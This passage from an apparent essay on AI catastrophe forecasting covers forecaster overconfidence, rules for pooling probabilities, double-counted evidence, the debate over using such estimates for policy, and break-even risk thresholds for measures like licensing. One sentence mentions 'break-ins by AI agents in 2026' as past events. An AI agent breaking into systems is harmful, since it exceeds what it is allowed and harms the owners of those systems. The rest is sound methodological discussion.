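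None of these corrections would fix overconfidence. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* reports a survey in which experts gave ranges that they expected to contain the outcome 75% of the time. On average, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the experts' ranges, and laypeople did worse. The pandemic was more severe than most of the experts had predicted, whereas the 2014 Ebola outbreak was milder than experts had expected. Overconfidence is therefore a reason to widen the range around each figure in both directions, not to raise or lower the figure.

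Beard and colleagues rated ten methods on four criteria, including rigour and handling of uncertainty, and no method did well on all four. Opinion surveys scored medium for rigour and low for handling uncertainty, while extrapolation from historical data scored low on both. They preferred structured methods such as Delphi studies, and suggested using them for AI because every AI estimate in their review relied on someone's subjective opinion. The 2026 Delphi study partly followed that advice, but its loose definition of catastrophe left the question unclear despite the careful procedure.

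*Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, summarizes Seth Baum's reply to the review. Baum observes that the methods that were easiest to use tended to give the poorest results. Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted this in a second paper, *Existential Risk Assessment*, but thought that researchers could easily improve both ease of use and quality. The conversion above is about as easy as a method can be, so Baum's observation is a reason to treat its results as rough.

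### Pooling two forecasts of the same event

Pooling means combining several probabilities for the same event into one. Pooling the researchers' 10% with the superforecasters' 0.38% makes no sense, because the two groups answered different questions. But the 2022 tournament asked both superforecasters and AI experts for the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humans within a five-year period by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 2.13% and the experts' was 12%.

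The plain average is (2.13% + 12%) / 2, or 7.1%. A common alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p):

- superforecasters: 0.0213 / 0.9787 = 0.0218
- AI experts: 0.12 / 0.88 = 0.1364
- geometric mean: √(0.0218 × 0.1364) = 0.0545, which is a probability of 5.2%

Taking the geometric mean of the odds is equivalent to averaging their logarithms. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), the advantage of this method is that it gives significant weight to experts' very low probabilities. If the superforecasters had said 0.0213%, a hundredth of their actual estimate, the plain average would have fallen only from 7.1% to 6.0%, while the geometric mean would have fallen from 5.2% to 0.5%.

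This sensitivity is useful if the very low forecast reflects real knowledge, but dangerous if it is a mistake. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post that makes the opposing case, gives the example of someone who hears forecasts of 1% and 10% from two experts and doesn't know which to trust. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the chance of the event is the average, 5.5%. The geometric mean, 3.2%, is too low here.

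Which rule is correct therefore depends on how the forecasts relate to each other. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out the conditions under which each common rule gives the right probability. Averaging is correct when exactly one of several alternatives applies, and the geometric mean when both forecasters repeat the same evidence or both exaggerate what they know in a particular way. When two forecasters start from the same probability and then learn independent things, the right method is to multiply their odds and divide once by the odds they started from. For the tournament's two medians, these rules give:

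| Relationship between the two forecasts | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| One group is right, each with equal probability | 7.1% |
| Both groups repeat or exaggerate their evidence | 5.2% |
| Independent evidence, both started from 50% | 0.3% |
| Independent evidence, both started from 5% | 5.3% |
| Independent evidence, both started from 1% | 23% |

The last three results differ so much because the evidence implied by a forecast of 2.13% depends on the probability the forecaster started from. Someone who started from 50% has found strong evidence against a catastrophe, but someone who started from 1% has found evidence for one.

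The starting point also complicates the popular practice of making pooled forecasts more extreme to improve them. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) shows that a weighted average of differing forecasts is never the best use of the forecasters' information. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) gives one reason. Averaging two experts' forecasts counts the information they started with twice, which pulls the result too far towards the starting probability. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) finds that a small push towards 0% or 100% is more likely to improve one kind of average than to harm it. Tammet and colleagues cite two studies in which such pushes improved scores in forecasting tournaments.

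But for a rare event, pushing the forecast towards 0% may move it in the wrong direction. Satopää and Ungar recommend moving the average away from the probability forecasters would give before they had any specific information. If that was 1%, the correction should raise the pooled estimate of an AI catastrophe. Nobody knows what probability the tournament's participants would have given before hearing any arguments about AI, so there is no good basis for making this correction.

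The plain average seems most defensible here. The two groups had spent months discussing the same arguments, so their evidence was far from independent, and many of their disagreements came from differences in worldview. It is as if one worldview is roughly right and we don't know which. The two worldviews needn't get equal weight, though. Someone with 80% confidence in the superforecasters' worldview would get 0.8 × 2.13% + 0.2 × 12%, or 4.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor would favour the superforecasters if they had to choose, because trained forecasters have outperformed subject experts in the past. But in this tournament the two groups were about equally accurate on short-run questions, and the experts did better on AI.

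The choice of rule can change a decision. Tammet and colleagues prove that averaging, the geometric mean and plain multiplication of odds always agree on whether an event is more likely than not. But a government wouldn't wait to act until a catastrophe was more likely than not. If a safety measure is worth taking only when the risk exceeds 6%, the plain average is high enough to justify it but the geometric mean isn't.

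### Counting the same evidence twice

The researchers' 40% and the strict base rate of 60% may not be independent estimates of management failure, because the researchers' answers may already reflect how badly governments handled climate change and tobacco. Carlsmith, for example, draws on climate policy, nuclear power and human cloning in the report behind his estimate.

*A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* describes dependence between forecasters as one of the main obstacles to combining their judgements, and notes that highly correlated sources are unlikely to improve accuracy. Suppose the survey of researchers and the historical record had both implied a 60% chance of failure (odds of 1.5). If the two estimates were independent and both had started from 50%, we would multiply the odds to get 2.25, or 69%. But the answer should stay at 60% if the researchers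 were only repeating what they knew about history.

The actual figures are 40% and 60%. How to combine them depends on what the researchers believed about governments before they considered anything specific to AI:

| Where the researchers started | Combined odds of failure | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, ignoring history | 0.67 × 1.5 / 1 = 1 | 50% |
| 60%, from all eight cases | 0.67 × 1.5 / 1.5 = 0.67 | 40% |
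| 75%, from climate and tobacco alone | 0.67 × 1.5 / 3 = 0.33 | 25% |

If the researchers had already taken all eight cases into account, history adds nothing to their estimate. The last row is more surprising because the combined estimate is lower than both figures that went into it. Researchers who think only of the two best-known failures start with an overly pessimistic view of governments. If they still arrive at 40%, what they know about AI must be quite reassuring, and correcting their view of history lowers the estimate further.

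No survey has asked researchers which historical cases they had in mind, so we can't tell which row is closest. A survey could easily ask this, and it could also show a random half of its respondents the list of eight cases before they give their estimates. If the two halves gave similar answers, the researchers had either already taken the cases into account or considered them irrelevant.

The 2024 survey predates the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, so updating its respondents' estimate on those events doesn't count them twice. Forecasts made in late 2026 may already take the break-ins into account.

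Dependence between respondents in a single survey causes the same problem, because researchers who attend the same conferences and read the same papers may share errors that a larger sample doesn't remove.

### Whether such numbers can justify policy

Journalists and academics have attacked the practice of giving probabilities for AI catastrophe. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that combining expert predictions only turns many baseless numbers into one. Her argument holds for errors that all the experts share, but combining forecasts can still remove errors that differ between them.

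Narayanan and Kapoor make a more careful case. They object to governments using forecasts of AI risk to justify burdensome restrictions, but not to forecasting as an academic exercise, and they think forecasts may help companies. An astronomer estimating asteroid risk can use records of thousands of small impacts and the physics of larger ones. AI forecasters have no such data or theory, so they can't show a sceptic why the estimate should be 3% and not 0.03%. A government that banned the open release of AI models would be asking the people who benefit from them to make a sacrifice based on that estimate.

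Narayanan and Kapoor also think the numbers mislead politicians. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They would use that label only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. If officials interpret the same number so differently, listeners learn little more from it than that the speaker is worried.

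Their deepest worry is about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. Suppose a safety rule costs $50 billion and might prevent a catastrophe that would kill 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. If a government values each life at $1 million, the loss would be $800 trillion, so the rule pays for itself if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.006 percentage points. That is about one part in 2,000 of the risk using the AI experts' estimate of 12%, or one part in 340 using the superforecasters' 2.13%. Almost any published estimate would justify the rule, so an error in the estimate could commit a government to vast spending.

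Defenders of these estimates reply that governments can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. A government that rejects the rule because of its cost acts as if the rule would lower the risk by less than 0.006 percentage points. Leaving that judgement unstated makes it harder to criticise. Beard and colleagues add that governments need numbers because they have to choose which dangers to spend money on, and sometimes have to accept more of one risk to reduce another. They also say that anyone who gives a subjective probability should set out the reasons for it, so that others can challenge or update them.

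This reply shows that governments can't stay neutral, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Rejecting the rule implies only a limit on how much the government thinks the rule would reduce the risk. The government might think that catastrophe is unlikely, or that the rule wouldn't work. It might also refuse for an unrelated reason, such as believing it has no right to restrict people on such weak evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom, and arithmetic can't settle whether they are right.

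Their own position also depends on a forecast, because they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader of the essay replied that nobody can be confident in that forecast if nobody can estimate the risk.

Researchers who study expert elicitation, the systematic collection of expert judgements, support its use under stricter conditions than most AI surveys meet. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, defines it as seeking "carefully reasoned judgments" from experts about something uncertain in their own field. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, distinguishes topics on which experts know enough to make informed predictions from topics on which nobody does. By this standard, AI researchers could give useful judgements about how hard it is to control a system, but not about treaties. Morgan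 also warns against treating elicitation as a cheap substitute for research. It is appropriate when the best available research still leaves too much uncertainty for a decision that can't wait.

Morgan doesn't recommend replacing the numbers with words, and the abstract of the 2014 paper calls purely qualitative language about uncertainty inadequate. In *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, the European Food Safety Authority goes further and expects nearly all of its assessments to need expert judgements of probability. Its procedure includes defining the question precisely, reviewing the evidence and recording the experts' reasoning. This is a useful precedent for a public regulator relying on subjective probabilities, but food scientists usually have far more data on contaminants than anyone has on AI catastrophe.

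The two sides agree more on method than on policy. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts should come with a clear account of the process and evidence behind them, and they praise the 2022 tournament for providing one. They would ignore surveys that publish only totals. Beard and colleagues similarly complain that researchers often hide their reasoning and uncertainty because revealing them could hurt their reputations.

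### Choosing policies that suit a range of estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with many possible levels of risk and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A way to apply the first part of this advice is to calculate the risk at which each measure starts to be worth its cost, and compare it with the range of published estimates. The measures in this table are real options, but the costs and effects are invented:

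| Measure | Cost, as a share of the loss from a catastrophe | Share of the risk removed | Worthwhile if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 0.001% | 2% | 0.05% |
| Licensing of powerful models | 0.5% | 20% | 2.5% |
| A long pause in development | 4% | 30% | 13.3% |

The last column is the cost divided by the share of the risk removed. If the true risk is between 2.13% and 12%, incident reporting is always worthwhile and the long pause never is. Only the decision about licensing depends on which estimate is right. Baum argues more generally that quantifying a risk is important only when the number affects a decision. Someone choosing between reporting and a pause could skip the argument about pooling.

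Wrongly rejecting licensing would do much more harm than wrongly adopting it. If the risk is 2.13%, adopting licensing would produce a net loss of about 0.07% of the loss from a catastrophe. If the risk is 12%, rejecting it would forgo a net benefit of 1.9% of that loss, about 26 times as much. A government that wanted to avoid the larger mistake would adopt licensing even though it is slightly wasteful at the low end of the range. Requiring every policy to be useful when the risk is negligible would rule out licensing, unless it had other benefits such as preventing fraud. In another part of the reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the reader argues that policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk is high.

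Anyone reporting a range must also decide how to describe its quality. Beard and colleagues recommend the IPCC's practice of stating how likely something is separately from how confident one is in that judgement. The implied 40% chance of management failure would then carry a low-confidence label.

The RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests relying even less on the probability estimate. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because such a war is plausible and would have severe consequences. The review recommends preparing for AI in the same way and naming in advance the observations that would lead governments to reconsider their plans. Its examples include AI systems completing weeks-long software projects without human help, and the automation of more than half of AI research.

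Such triggers let a government postpone an expensive measure until there is better evidence for it, but they work only if the government can respond before the danger arrives. Even in aviation, one of the quicker of the eight cases, binding rules took seven years. If a trigger gives two years' warning, a legislature that starts drafting a licensing law then will probably finish too late. It would have to pass the law beforehand and have it take effect when the trigger is met.
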